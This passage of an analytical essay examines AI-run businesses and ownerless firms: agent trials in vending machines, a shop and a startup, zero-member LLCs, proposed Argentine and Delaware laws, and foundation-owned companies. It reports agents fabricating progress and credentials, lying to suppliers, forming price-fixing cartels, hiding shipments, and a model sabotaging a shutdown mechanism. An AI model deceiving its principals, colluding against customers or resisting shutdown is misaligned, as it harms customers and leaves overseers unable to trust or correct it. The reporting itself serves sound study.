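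Luna calculated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. If that means sales, the figure looks too low. Rent is about $247 a day, and two full-time workers at, say, $20 an hour would cost another $229, which leaves about $24 a day to buy everything the shop sells. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that a visitor from the news site SFGate in September found the shop empty of customers and losing money quickly.

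Many human shopkeepers also lose money in their first months, so Luna's losses aren't strong evidence that AI can't run a shop. Axel Backlund, one of the founders, thought Luna could do each individual task but might lack some strategic ability needed to make a profit. That seems reasonable, because someone can order candles, set prices and arrange shifts well without asking whether the neighbourhood wants another candle shop.

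Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* tests this kind of judgement more directly by having AI systems think of their own businesses and try to make money from real customers. Its results list 15 businesses, including a same-day printer of funeral programmes and a translation service. Together they had made 12 sales, and all 15 had lost money, for a total loss of $2,742. These losses are small for new businesses, but so far there is no profit to reinvest. At the average loss of $183, Byrnes's 100,000 simultaneous businesses would lose about $18 million.

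The journalist Evan Ratliff founded a software start-up, HurumoAI, and shared the job of chief executive with an AI agent called Kyle (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*). Other agents ran technology, marketing and personnel. Within three months, and with a lot of structure, they produced a working prototype of Sloth Surf, an app that browses the web for people who want to procrastinate and emails them a summary.

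Running the company took Ratliff more work than he expected, because he had to check whether the agents had done what they reported. The technology agent reported that mobile performance had risen by 40 percent when nobody had done any development. Kyle claimed a Stanford degree and an investment of more than $1 million. Ratliff estimated that a tenth of what the agents told him was made up, and once a false claim entered their memory, they treated it as fact. They also tended to stop working unless he prompted them. But when he joked about a company outing, they exchanged more than 150 messages about venues and used $30 of computing before he stopped them. By May 2026, the app had some users but the company had earned nothing.

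### From generosity to fraud

In the 2025 office trials, the agents were usually too generous. One of Andon Labs' agents offered $50 of store credit for $1 as part of a "Happy Hour". A customer asked for $50,000 of credit at that rate, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 price out of his new credit. It also agreed to sell another customer a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. By its own count, it had promised goods worth about $493,000 for $40 before it asked Andon Labs for advice and cancelled the orders.

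The agents also made false statements. Claudius told customers to send money to a payment account that didn't exist, and for about a day it claimed to be a person in a blue blazer. Another agent, asked who made sure prices were fair, described a pricing team and then invented names for its four members. Andon Labs found that nearly all the deception it recorded in 2025 was meant to please or reassure people. It saw no agent refuse to be shut down or seek more power than the business needed.

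Anthropic blames much of the generosity on training its models to be helpful, which makes them act like a friend who wants to be nice. A firm run like this would be harmless to its customers but wouldn't last long.

Later models were less easily fooled, but some became dishonest for profit. The instructions in *Vending-Bench 2* set maximising profit and the bank balance as the agent's primary goal and include the sentence "You will be judged solely on your bank account balance". In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and asked the supplier for a price of $1.00. When the supplier refused, the agent told a rival supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the rival matched that price. Andon Labs counts such a statement as a lie only if the true figure was visible to the model at the time or its written reasoning shows that it deliberately invented the number.

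GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not been charged for, and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 refused most refund requests and wrote in its notes a policy of concealing duplicate shipments.

Some AI agents fixed prices when several of them ran vending machines at the same location and could email one another. Claude Opus 4.6 got its rivals to raise the price of bottled water to $3 and steered them towards expensive suppliers. In another contest, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechFeed reported that it finished first with about $7,400. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its contests, and Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.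 The AI managers in these trials used coordination to overcharge customers, though it could also help a machine economy to keep investing.

The instructions alone don't explain this behaviour, because models with the same goal behaved very differently. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. GPT-6 Astra made the most money and, according to Andon Labs, never lied. So an order to maximise profit doesn't inevitably produce fraud, and an honest agent can win, at least in this simulation. However, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. Most models had only five or six runs, so it's hard to say how much honesty reduces earnings.

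Nobody lost real money to these lies, and a model might treat a real supplier differently from a simulated one. The false statements at Andon Market look more like errors than fraud. According to Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026), Luna told callers it had ordered tea from a particular vendor, although the shop doesn't sell tea. It didn't always tell job applicants that it was an AI. On the shop's website, Luna falsely claims "I own this store", but Andon Labs put up the money and holds the lease.

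### What people still did

In every real trial whose working arrangements the experimenters described, people supplied more than physical labour:

| Trial | Money and legal standing | Physical work | Correction and rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | Anthropic and Andon Labs set up the business | Andon Labs restocked the machines | People approved purchases, stopped an illegal contract and removed a false chief executive |
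| Andon Labs' office machines | Andon Labs installed the machines | Andon Labs restocked them for a fee | Staff handled refunds, reviewed emails and reminded agents to make a profit |
| Andon Market | Andon Labs provided the money, lease and permits, and legally employs the staff | Two shop workers | Staff settle pay when Luna cancels a shift |
| HurumoAI | Ratliff founded the company | Little needed for an app | Ratliff checked the agents' work and kept them going |

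The illegal contract in Project Vend was an agreement to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and its chief executive were ready to go ahead until an employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law that bans such contracts. The false chief executive was an employee named Mihir. When staff voted on a name for the AI chief executive, he suggested "Big Dawg", and a colleague convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for it. After someone suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius seems to have confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and announced that Mihir had won the job.

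Andon Market shows why some of this help is hard to remove. Andon Labs said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that the staff have guaranteed pay and full legal protection, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. Luna later dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Few human managers would have kept the worker, but Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written, and somebody had to remind it, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026).

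The founders also plan to replace Luna's model whenever a better one comes out. An ownerless firm has nobody outside it with the right to do this, so the firm itself would have to recognize that its management had fallen behind, choose a successor and pay for the change.

### What would settle the question

A convincing test would require a firm to cover all its costs for several years without a human rescue. Those costs would include rent, stock, taxes, computing and the market price of any human labour it used. A rescue would be a person cancelling a ruinous order, adding cash after a bad month or talking the agent out of an illegal contract. Paying someone to restock a fridge wouldn't count, because human-run firms also hire people. The firm would also have to find its own new products when the old ones stopped selling, since a business can survive for a while on an idea that a person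 gave it.

One success after thousands of failures wouldn't show that AIs can run businesses, because a few firms will survive by luck. Experimenters would need to announce every firm at the start, publish the accounts of those that failed, and give human managers the same money and premises for comparison. If the AI-run firms survived about as often and earned about as much, lack of competence would no longer be a serious objection. If they survived only while someone at Andon Labs was reading their messages, the accounts would also need to include that person's wages.

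## Whether the law allows a firm with no human owner

An AI manager that could run a shop for years without a rescue would still need somebody to sign the lease, as Andon Labs did for Andon Market, because software can't own property, make contracts, or sue and be sued in its own name. A company can, because it has what lawyers call legal personality. AI managers can use the legal personality of a company that people own, but a firm with no human owner needs a company that can legally exist without one.

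An ordinary corporation is poorly suited to an AI-run firm. Delaware, the most popular state for incorporating large American companies, requires directors to be human, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib note in *How to Count AIs* (2026). Dan-Cohen's Personless Corporation would have broken that rule when it replaced its last director with computers. A limited liability company (LLC) is more flexible because it doesn't need a board, and its owners, called members, can decide how to run it in their operating agreement, a contract.

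### A company with no members

The law professor Shawn Bayern found a way to use this freedom in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). Suppose Maria has written a program that translates documents, and she wants it to go into business for itself. In Bayern's scheme, she would take four steps:

1. She forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever the program decides.
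3. She transfers the program and some money to the company.
4. She withdraws from the company, and no one takes her place.

If this works, Maria will have created an ownerless firm. The company can own the program, keep what it earns and sue customers who don't pay. The program will control the company, which is a legal person, although the program itself is still not one.

The fourth step is the doubtful one. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that many American states have adopted, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. But an operating agreement can override many of the model law's rules, and Bayern argued that this is one of them. If he is right, Maria could write into the agreement that the company will carry on without members. Delaware's LLC statute is stricter and generally requires a company that loses its last member to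 find another or dissolve.

In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), Matthew Scherer rejected Bayern's reading. The reading is somewhat odd, because the model law defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, and once Maria leaves, there are no members. A judge might conclude that the agreement ended when she left, or that legislators who gave companies 90 days to find a new member didn't mean to let them go without one forever. Other critics thought Bayern had found nothing new, since trusts and corporations could already do much the same.

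Bayern replied in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) and doubted that courts would find a way to prevent the result. He has also suggested a fallback in which two LLCs each become the other's only member. Both would then always have a member, so the 90-day period would never start. His reading of the statute is plausible, but a judge who adopted it would have to accept an outcome that its drafters almost certainly never considered.

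No American court seems to have decided the question, but an ordinary lawsuit could raise it. A customer who lost money because of a bad translation could sue Maria, arguing that the company dissolved 90 days after she left and that she should have wound it up. The judge would have to decide whether the operating agreement could override the time limit, whether the program's decisions bound the company, and who should pay if they didn't.

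There are practical obstacles too. American banks have to identify a person who controls a company before they open an account for it, and the Internal Revenue Service asks for the name of a responsible individual before it issues a tax number. Maria could give her own name and then withdraw, but the records would soon be wrong. According to Fagan's *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), Bayern saw no functional need for an account to carry a name, since a bank could accept instructions from anyone with the right passcode. Banking regulators disagree. The company ClawBank claims that its AI agent formed an LLC in Ohio, but filing the papers is the easy part and doesn't settle who the members are.

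### Who would want one

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted Bayern's legal argument and found it alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he predicted that companies with no human controllers would do best in crime and terrorism, because their advantage over companies run by people is greatest there. The threat of prison limits what a person selling stolen card numbers is prepared to do, but it would not deter a program, and the police would find nobody at the company to arrest.

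LoPucki also doubted that governments could stop it. A company can move to another jurisdiction quickly and cheaply, and jurisdictions compete for its registration. American authorities often don't know who controls the companies they register, so they couldn't tell which ones had no human controller. That last point became stronger in March 2025, when the US Treasury exempted American companies from a rule that would have made them report the people who own or control them.

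His prediction about crime is less convincing. Criminals can already hide behind shell companies, and a program that steals card numbers can take payment in cryptocurrency without a company. Legal personality is much more useful to a business like the translation company, which may want to rent an office, enforce its contracts and borrow from a bank.

*Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law*, a 2023 article in *Science* by Daniel Gervais and John Nay, is more hopeful. It discusses an "interspecific" (between-species) legal system that would cover intelligent machines as well as people. Gervais and Nay treated the zero-member LLC as a likely way for AI to enter that system and wanted lawmakers to prepare for it. The advantage of a company, on this view, is that people it harms can sue it and a court can seize its assets. Nay later founded Norm AI, which worked with Delaware on its proposal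 for AI-run companies.

Some legislatures have tried to rule out legal personality for AI. A 2022 Idaho law denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals and inanimate objects, and a 2024 Utah law has a longer list that includes plants and bodies of water. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that some robots might become "electronic persons", but by 2020 it wanted any new rules to start from the position that AI systems have no legal personality.

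These laws would probably not stop Maria, because the legal person in her scheme is the LLC, not the program, and neither Idaho nor Utah intended to end legal personhood for companies. Thaddeus Claggett, a state representative in Ohio, introduced a bill in 2025 that comes closer to stopping her. It would bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as directors, officers or managers of a company. Even that bill might not cover a company whose human manager signed whatever the program gave him.

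### Software that nobody can own

Software can also end up without an owner or a company. Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts, which are programs that carry out transactions automatically on a blockchain. Users deposit cryptocurrency in a common pool and later withdraw it to a new address, which makes the money hard to trace. In 2020, the developers permanently gave up the power to change or remove the main contracts. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022 because North Korean hackers and other criminals had used it to launder money. Six users then sued the Treasury.

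In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its authority under the sanctions law, which allowed it to block property in which foreigners had an interest. The court reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that an owner can keep other people from using it. It concluded that these contracts weren't property because nobody could keep anyone from using them. The court recognised that the law might be out of date but left any change to Congress.

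The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, and a district judge soon barred it from enforcing them again. Prosecutors had more success against a person, Roman Storm, who was one of the developers. In August 2025, a jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but couldn't agree on charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions.

The Tornado Cash ruling interpreted one sanctions law and didn't create an ownerless firm. The contracts have no legal personality, so they can't sue anyone or rent an office. The case does show that software can keep providing a service after a government has tried to block it. But Tornado Cash is beyond government control only because nobody can change it, and a business that can't change its prices, suppliers or products is unlikely to last. An AI manager has to be able to change things and needs servers that belong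 to somebody, and both give a court a way to intervene. Courts would have more difficulty with an AI manager that ran on ordinary servers but kept its money in an unchangeable contract.

### Lost programs and their earnings

Fagan asks who should own a program that has lost its owner. His example is a program that writes, sends out and charges for a newsletter. If the record of its owner disappeared, the program would keep collecting subscriptions and paying for its servers. Fagan says the economist Tyler Cowen raised a similar problem. An AI agent can create other agents without anyone telling it to, and Cowen suggested that nobody owns the new agents.

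Fagan's main concern is tax, because governments can't easily tax income if they can't find who receives it. Suppose two programs prepare tax returns, and each spends $8 on a return and needs to keep $2 after tax. If profits are taxed at 20 percent, the program with a known owner has to charge $10.50, because it pays 50 cents of its $2.50 profit in tax. The untraceable program avoids the tax and can charge $10. If customers don't care which one they use, programs with known owners will lose business, and people will have a reason to make their ownership untraceable.

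Cowen thought it would be a bad idea to leave such agents untaxed. Fagan's solution is to find each one an owner, using two old doctrines of property law. Under accession, whoever owns a thing also owns what comes from it, as the owner of a cow owns her calf. Under first possession, an unowned thing belongs to whoever takes it first, as a wild fish belongs to the angler who lands it. He would apply them as follows:

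| Situation | Who becomes the owner |
|---|---|
| Someone can trace the program to its creator | The creator, by accession |
| No one can trace it, but it runs on a server that only one person or firm uses | That person or firm, by accession |
| No one can trace it, and it runs on a large cloud provider's servers | Whoever first gains decrypted access and takes custody |
| No one can trace it, and capturing it costs more than it is worth | Whoever captures it, with a bounty from the government or a charity |

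For example, if a program would earn its captor $20,000 but breaking the encryption would cost $30,000, nobody would bother without a bounty of at least $10,000. Bounties would be particularly useful for programs that do harm, because such programs may be worth very little to an honest owner.

Under these rules, a program would be without an owner only temporarily, like lost property. But it could be hard to tell whether a program really had no owner. A hacker could break into a business whose owner merely valued her privacy, then claim that he couldn't trace her. A public notice, with time for an owner to come forward, would reduce this risk.

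The rules also seem not to cover Bayern's company. If Maria's scheme works, the LLC owns the translation program, and anyone who broke in and took it would be stealing from the LLC. A court would have to dissolve the company before anyone could claim the program. The validity of the zero-member LLC is therefore more important than it looks, since it would decide whether someone who takes an ownerless firm's property is a lawful finder or a thief.

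### What Argentina's bill allows

Argentina has come closest to proposing a company without human owners, at least by its president's account. Javier Milei's government sent Congress a reform of company law on 29 May 2026. Within days, Milei promoted "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times*, the Buenos Aires Times (2026) reported. He wrote that "human shareholders may participate, but are not required," according to Futurism.

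The bill itself is more modest. According to a summary by the law firm Marval, *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, it would let a company do business through algorithms or AI agents without any employees, as long as it put "Automated" in its name. A company can have no employees and still have owners. If one of its shareholders were another company, Milei's sentence could be literally true of a firm that people owned indirectly. *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill allows a company with no shareholders at all, but the lawyers' summaries describe a company without staff.

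Accounts also differ on who would manage an automated company. CNA reported in July that it would need a human administrator, and that using AI to make decisions wouldn't excuse administrators from supervising the results. According to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*, computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires read the original text as even allowing AI agents to sit on boards in place of people.

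The Senate may settle this by changing the text. Ybarra (2026), in *Senado*, reported that committee debate resumed in August despite criticism of the reform. That month Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced that her side wanted to require identifiable people to be responsible for automated companies. She would have had little reason to seek this change if the original text had clearly put a person in charge. As of October 2026, the bill was still in the Senate and could change again.

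The bill's other new type of company is even less suitable for an ownerless firm. It is based on the decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, in which members hold digital tokens and vote on proposals, and programs on a blockchain carry out the rules. The company's administrators would have to be human. Only people who had already proved their identity could acquire a share, and if someone altered the program so that it no longer identified the members, the company would have to dissolve. CNA quoted a former president of Bitcoin Argentina who doubted that an industry built on anonymity would accept this. A government spokesperson replied that anonymous organisations could continue outside the law but wouldn't get its benefits.

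The same concern appears in the title of a rival bill in the lower house, Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, which ends with the words for "human responsibility". The bill would identify the real owners of companies.

The newspaper El Cronista raised an earlier problem. Founders have to pay in a quarter of a company's capital at the start, and an AI system has no money until someone gives it some. This supports Alexander's argument about how firms begin, though it doesn't rule out Maria's kind of exit later.

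### Prison and bankruptcy

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that nobody can put an AI system in prison. In his view, a company run by one might exploit legal loopholes or take risks that would frighten a human executive, and a country that recognised such companies could end up with powerful organisations for which no person was directly responsible. Milei answered that courts can't jail corporations either, but can fine them, seize their assets or close them down. The Buenos Aires Herald reported the exchange in *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*.

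Milei's answer assumes, as he said openly, that the AI system values its own survival or resources. There is some evidence that a few systems do. Arbel and colleagues cite tests from 2025 in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down in 79 of 100 runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when they were told that no other copy of them existed. A system that values its survival might obey the law to avoid liquidation, but it might instead hide its assets from the court. Dissolving a company also doesn't delete the model that runs it, which may be managing a thousand other companies.

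At the other extreme, the threat of bankruptcy can't do much to deter a manager that doesn't keep track of its costs. Claudius, which ran one of the office shops, sold its metal cubes at a loss despite a warning about bankruptcy.

Even a perfectly rational AI manager would be hard to deter if its company had little to lose. Suppose the company has $50,000 and can save $20,000 by skipping a safety check, but skipping it carries a 5 percent chance of causing $2 million of harm. The average harm is $100,000, five times the saving. But if the harm occurs, the company can lose only its $50,000 and the $20,000 it saved. Five percent of $70,000 is $3,500, so skipping the check leaves the company $16,500 better off on average. The company's average loss would exceed the saving only if it started with more than $380,000.

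Harari's point about prison is strongest here. A human director who skips the check may go to prison however little money the company has, so the threat still works when fines don't. Milei is right that limited liability creates the same temptation in ordinary companies, and that legislators haven't abolished those companies because of it, but ordinary companies have people who can be punished personally.

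Milei's better argument was that if AI-run businesses are going to appear anyway, recognising them would let the authorities monitor, fine and dissolve them. Gervais and Nay make a similar case for using the company to bring AI under the law. This is a reason to register such firms, but not a reason to let them operate without a responsible person. iProfesional's *¿Puede una empresa dejar sus decisiones en manos de la inteligencia artificial?* argues for requiring one, because somebody who is wrongly refused a loan by an AI needs to know whom to sue.

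### Delaware's single member

Delaware's draft law is meant to address the shortage of assets directly. It would create a type of company called an Artificial Intelligence Company, in which an AI agent runs daily operations and logs its actions. Each company would have a single member, a person or another entity, who must keep it adequately capitalised. According to WHYY, the member would be liable for the company's debts only after failing in that duty or using the company to commit fraud or break the law. The company could have any lawful purpose except banking, whether or not for profit.

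An Artificial Intelligence Company is run by AI but owned by its member, so it has a human owner unless that member is an entity that no person owns. If one such company could be the only member of another, two of them could form Bayern's circle, with each the other's only member and each having a duty to fund the other. The final law could prevent this by requiring a person at the end of every chain of ownership.

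The duty to provide enough capital seems sensible, but its effect depends heavily on what "adequately" means. In the safety-check example, a little over $380,000 would be enough to make a rational manager do the check, but paying the victims in full would take $2 million. A small translation business might never raise that much, although insurance could cover part of it. If the member is itself a company with no money, making it liable for the shortfall won't help the victims.

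Critics of the draft focus on liability. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the proposal "a solution in search of a problem" and worried that it would let businesses outsource their liability. Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia saw no overall plan for dealing with the harm AI-run companies could do. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, replied that the aim was to define where liability falls, not to shield anyone from it. The draft does define it, but under the usual rule for LLCs, victims could still go unpaid if an honest, well-funded company made a very expensive mistake.

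Delaware would begin with a "regulatory sandbox", in which a committee and an administrator supervise a limited experiment. Organisations would have 30 months to apply. Bruner complained that the state had given few details of how this would work or whom it would let in. State senator Stephanie Hansen was uneasy because AI agents had recently escaped from the technical sandboxes meant to contain them. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the state's sandbox subcommittee, said the two kinds of sandbox were as different as a firewall and a fire code, and that a failure of the technical kind was no reason to abandon the regulatory kind.

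Callahan is right about the difference, but rules for AI agents still rely on safeguards that usually work. If an agent can escape a closed test environment, a supervisor can't be sure that its activity log is complete. In background material obtained by WHYY, Norm AI's executives acknowledge that the behaviour of AI agents may not be fully predictable. The state wouldn't say whether it was paying Norm AI, which builds laws and regulations into AI systems and might well find customers among the new companies. Delaware's lawmakers are due to consider the draft in January 2027.

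### Punishing the right machine

Arbel and colleagues think companies could solve a problem that a log alone can't. In their example, a woman lets an AI assistant speed up her home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults systems from several other companies. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because her network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the systems no longer exist, and the rest deny responsibility.

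According to Arbel and colleagues, the law needs two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification connects an AI system's action to the person responsible for it. "Thick" identification sorts AI systems into groups that pursue the same goals, so that a penalty falls on the group that did the harm. They illustrate the need for thick identification with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishment won't change Betty's behavior.

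Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that AI systems run and identifiable people own. Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, and only actions taken with it would legally count as the company's. The human owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AI systems. A court could trace any contract or payment to the company and then to its owner, who might be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

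They rely on the managers' own interests for thick identification. An AI system needs money and computing power whatever its goals are, and an A-corp would hold both. A manager that gave spending power to a system with different goals could lose everything, so it would choose its subordinates carefully and check on them. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money. Those that survived would each pursue a fairly consistent set of goals. They would take precautions against lawsuits because paying damages would leave less to spend on those goals. None of this requires the AI systems to be conscious or to care about the law.

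This supports Milei's argument better than the reason he gave, because it doesn't require the AI system to value its own existence. The system only has to want something that costs money. But the shortage of assets is still a problem, since a company with $50,000 would still skip the safety check. Consistent goals also aren't necessarily good ones, and the A-corp that survives could pursue nothing but making steel.

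The example of the twins also suggests a weakness in the plan. Arbel and colleagues consider a version in which Anna and Betty are both happy as long as either one gets what she wants, so Anna will gladly take the punishment for Betty and give Betty her property before the court can seize it. Two A-corps run by copies of one model might behave the same way if the copies shared a goal. One could move its money to the other before a court fined it into bankruptcy. The law on fraudulent transfers is meant for such cases, but someone first has to notice that the two companies are connected. A shared human owner will appear in the register, but if the companies have no owners, there may be nothing on paper to link them.

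## How existing organisations without owners have fared

Some breweries, universities and blockchain programs have operated for years with nobody entitled to their profits. Their history is the closest thing to a test of whether a business can last without an owner and what happens to its surplus.

### Foundations that own companies

The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled the Danish brewery Carlsberg since 1882. The foundation is an industrial foundation, which has no owners but holds a controlling stake in a business. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) describes how such a foundation usually begins. An entrepreneur near the end of his career gives it his shares, writes its charter and picks the first board. Under Danish law, he can't take the gift back. When a board member leaves, the others generally choose the replacement, so the board can renew itself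 indefinitely.

These firms are controlled in different ways. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the whole Carlsberg board. At the German engineering company Bosch, a charitable foundation holds nearly all the shares, while a separate trust holds nearly all the votes.

Industrial foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies, even though economists would normally expect their board members, who have so little at stake, to run a company badly. These members receive a fixed fee and no shares, and nobody outside can vote them out or buy the company against their wishes.

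In *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (2018), Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues followed 394 foundation-owned firms from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 other Danish firms. They estimated that 30 percent of foundation-owned firms survive past the age of 40, against 10 percent of the others.

Part of that gap arises because a founder may hand over his company to a foundation 30 years after starting it, so companies that failed young never had the chance to become foundation-owned. It is fairer to compare only firms that reached age 30. Of 100 such foundation-owned firms, about 70 survive to age 60, compared with about 20 of 100 other firms.

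Even this comparison favours the foundations, because the study can count a firm as gone when another company absorbs it. If a family sells a thriving bakery chain to a larger rival, the chain may be counted as gone, whereas a foundation can refuse every offer. When Thomsen and colleagues compared foundation-owned firms with family firms alone, the difference in closures and takeovers was no longer statistically significant. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) added in *Corrigendum* that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped to fund the research. It would be good to have the figures confirmed by other researchers, although the funding doesn't make them wrong.

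On profit and growth, Thomsen (2018), in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, reviewed a series of studies, many of them his own:

| Period | Foundation-owned firms studied | Profitability against other firms | Sales growth against other firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982–92 | A sample from Denmark's 300 largest non-financial companies | No significant difference | No significant difference |
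| 1996–99 | 20 of 171 companies on the Copenhagen exchange | Similar | Not covered |
| 2003–09 | Danish and Swedish companies, listed and unlisted | Higher if listed, lower if unlisted | Slower |
| 2000–12 | All Danish foundation-owned companies | Lower overall, but higher among large firms | Slower |

Hansmann and Thomsen warn against reading too much into the good results. Foreign buyers often take over Denmark's most profitable investor-owned companies, which removes them from the stock exchange and therefore from the comparison. Foundations also have trouble raising money without giving up control, which can make them look more efficient than they are. Suppose one $1 million project returns 15 percent and another returns 10 percent. A firm that can afford only the first earns 15 percent on its money, while a firm that does both earns 12.5 percent but makes $100,000 more.

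Danish firms with nobody to collect the profits have competed for decades in beer, shipping and medicine, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a business needs a residual claimant. Monopoly doesn't seem to explain their survival, since they sell more abroad than other Danish companies do. Pressure from lenders doesn't seem to explain it either, because they borrow less.

Hansmann and Thomsen looked for an explanation in how 110 of the foundations were set up. The companies did better when the foundation's board could judge them as an outside owner would, for instance because it didn't share members with the company's board. Managers may find a separate board harder to win over, or its members may come to see themselves as standing in for the founder and want his company to succeed. Hansmann and Thomsen prefer the second explanation, though they can't separate the two with their data.

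The first reason would count against an AI-run firm whose board and chief executive ran on the same model, as the two agents in Project Vend did. The second depends on pride and loyalty. Software may not need these if it has the right goal, but someone would have to give it that goal.

These boards do use their power. In 2025, after Novo Nordisk lost ground in the weight-loss drug market, its chairman and six other directors left in a dispute with the foundation, whose own chairman replaced the company's chairman. Thomsen and colleagues found that managers were more likely to lose their jobs after a financial loss at a foundation-owned firm than at a family firm, perhaps because dismissing a relative is awkward.

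### Where the surplus goes

Industrial foundations typically put the company first and give to charity from what is left. The charter of the Hempel Foundation, which owns a Danish paint maker, lists maintaining and developing the company as its first purpose, and allows gifts to good causes only to the extent that the foundation has fulfilled that purpose.

The law professor Rasmus Feldthusen reports that Denmark's roughly 1,400 business foundations gave away about 18.6 billion kroner in 2023. At the end of that year, Novo Holdings, which manages the Novo Nordisk Foundation's wealth, had assets of 1,114 billion kroner. All the foundations together gave away less than 2 percent of what that one foundation owned. Much of its wealth was stock in Novo Nordisk, which it couldn't give away without weakening its control of the company, so the low figure doesn't prove hoarding. But the foundations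 have no shareholders who could ask for more.

*Why Do Universities Have Endowments?* (Hansmann 1990) questioned why American universities accumulate so much wealth. In 1988, Yale had an endowment of $2.1 billion, and Hansmann guessed that its buildings, art and books were worth roughly the same. A business would have borrowed part of the money for its buildings, but Yale owned them outright and had the endowment as well. When a university adds to its endowment, it has less to spend on current students and research.

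He checked the usual justifications against what universities had done. If endowments were reserves for hard times, universities should have drawn on their capital in the 1970s, when their budgets were badly strained, but he found little sign that they had. If endowments protected universities from political pressure, they should have grown along with government funding. But Yale's endowment shrank relative to its budget for three decades after the Second World War, while government money became more important. Many donors require a university to keep their gifts forever, but about a third of the average endowment in 1985 carried no such condition.

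Hansmann suspected that some university trustees had come to treat the endowment as the goal and education as a means to it, or even as a drain on it. Trustees mostly come from business and find it hard to judge teaching, but they can easily see whether a fund has grown. Staff may also like a large reserve because it makes their jobs safer. He saw similar behaviour in nonprofit hospitals and in insurance companies that nominally belonged to their customers. The monasteries of ninth-century China and sixteenth-century England grew so rich that the state seized their property, partly because people thought they gave too little in return.

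An AI manager has no job to protect in the ordinary sense, but it could easily make the trustees' mistake, because a bank balance is much easier to measure than the good a firm does. The vending machine agents were given their bank balance as a goal.

Later research supports part of Hansmann's suspicion. Core, Guay and Verdi found in *Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-Profit Firms* that nonprofits with unusually large endowments tended to keep them year after year, without expanding their programmes or investments faster than others. In a replication, Calabrese and Gupta (2019) confirmed the result for programme spending but found that these nonprofits did add more buildings and other fixed assets, which may not have been what their patients or students needed.

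Some scholars have also defended large reserves. Fisman and Hubbard (2003), in *The Role of Nonprofit Endowments*, point out that a nonprofit needs savings because it has no shareholders to absorb its losses, though savings also give its managers more freedom to misuse money. The economist Caroline Hoxby goes further in *Endowment Management Based on a Positive Model of the University*, arguing that certain universities will need an endowment if their purpose is to add as much as possible to society's knowledge. Hansmann himself concluded that nobody could say whether the endowments were too big or too small. He added that the waste was probably limited, because universities invest the money in shares and bonds, where other people can use it productively.

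The last point would hold for an AI-run firm too, but an endowment also makes a university less obliged to respond to the students, donors and governments that fund it, as HistPhil (2025) explains in a discussion of Hansmann's article. This is welcome when a government is bullying a university. However, an ownerless firm with enough investments could likewise survive without customers, since the returns would pay its bills. The argument that useless firms close for lack of customers would then be much weaker, at least until the investments failed.

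### Programs without an operator

Foundations and universities have no owners but rely on many staff, while some blockchain programs come closer to running by themselves. The best-known failure is The DAO, an investment fund that operated through a program on the Ethereum blockchain. In four weeks in spring 2016, it sold tokens for about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency. Much like shareholders, token holders could vote on investments and share in the returns, but the fund had no board or chief executive.

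On 17 June, less than three weeks after the sale ended, an attacker began to drain the fund. The program paid out money before updating the account's balance, so the attacker could withdraw the same money repeatedly, and took about a third of the fund. The token holders couldn't repair the program in time because any proposal required a long voting period.

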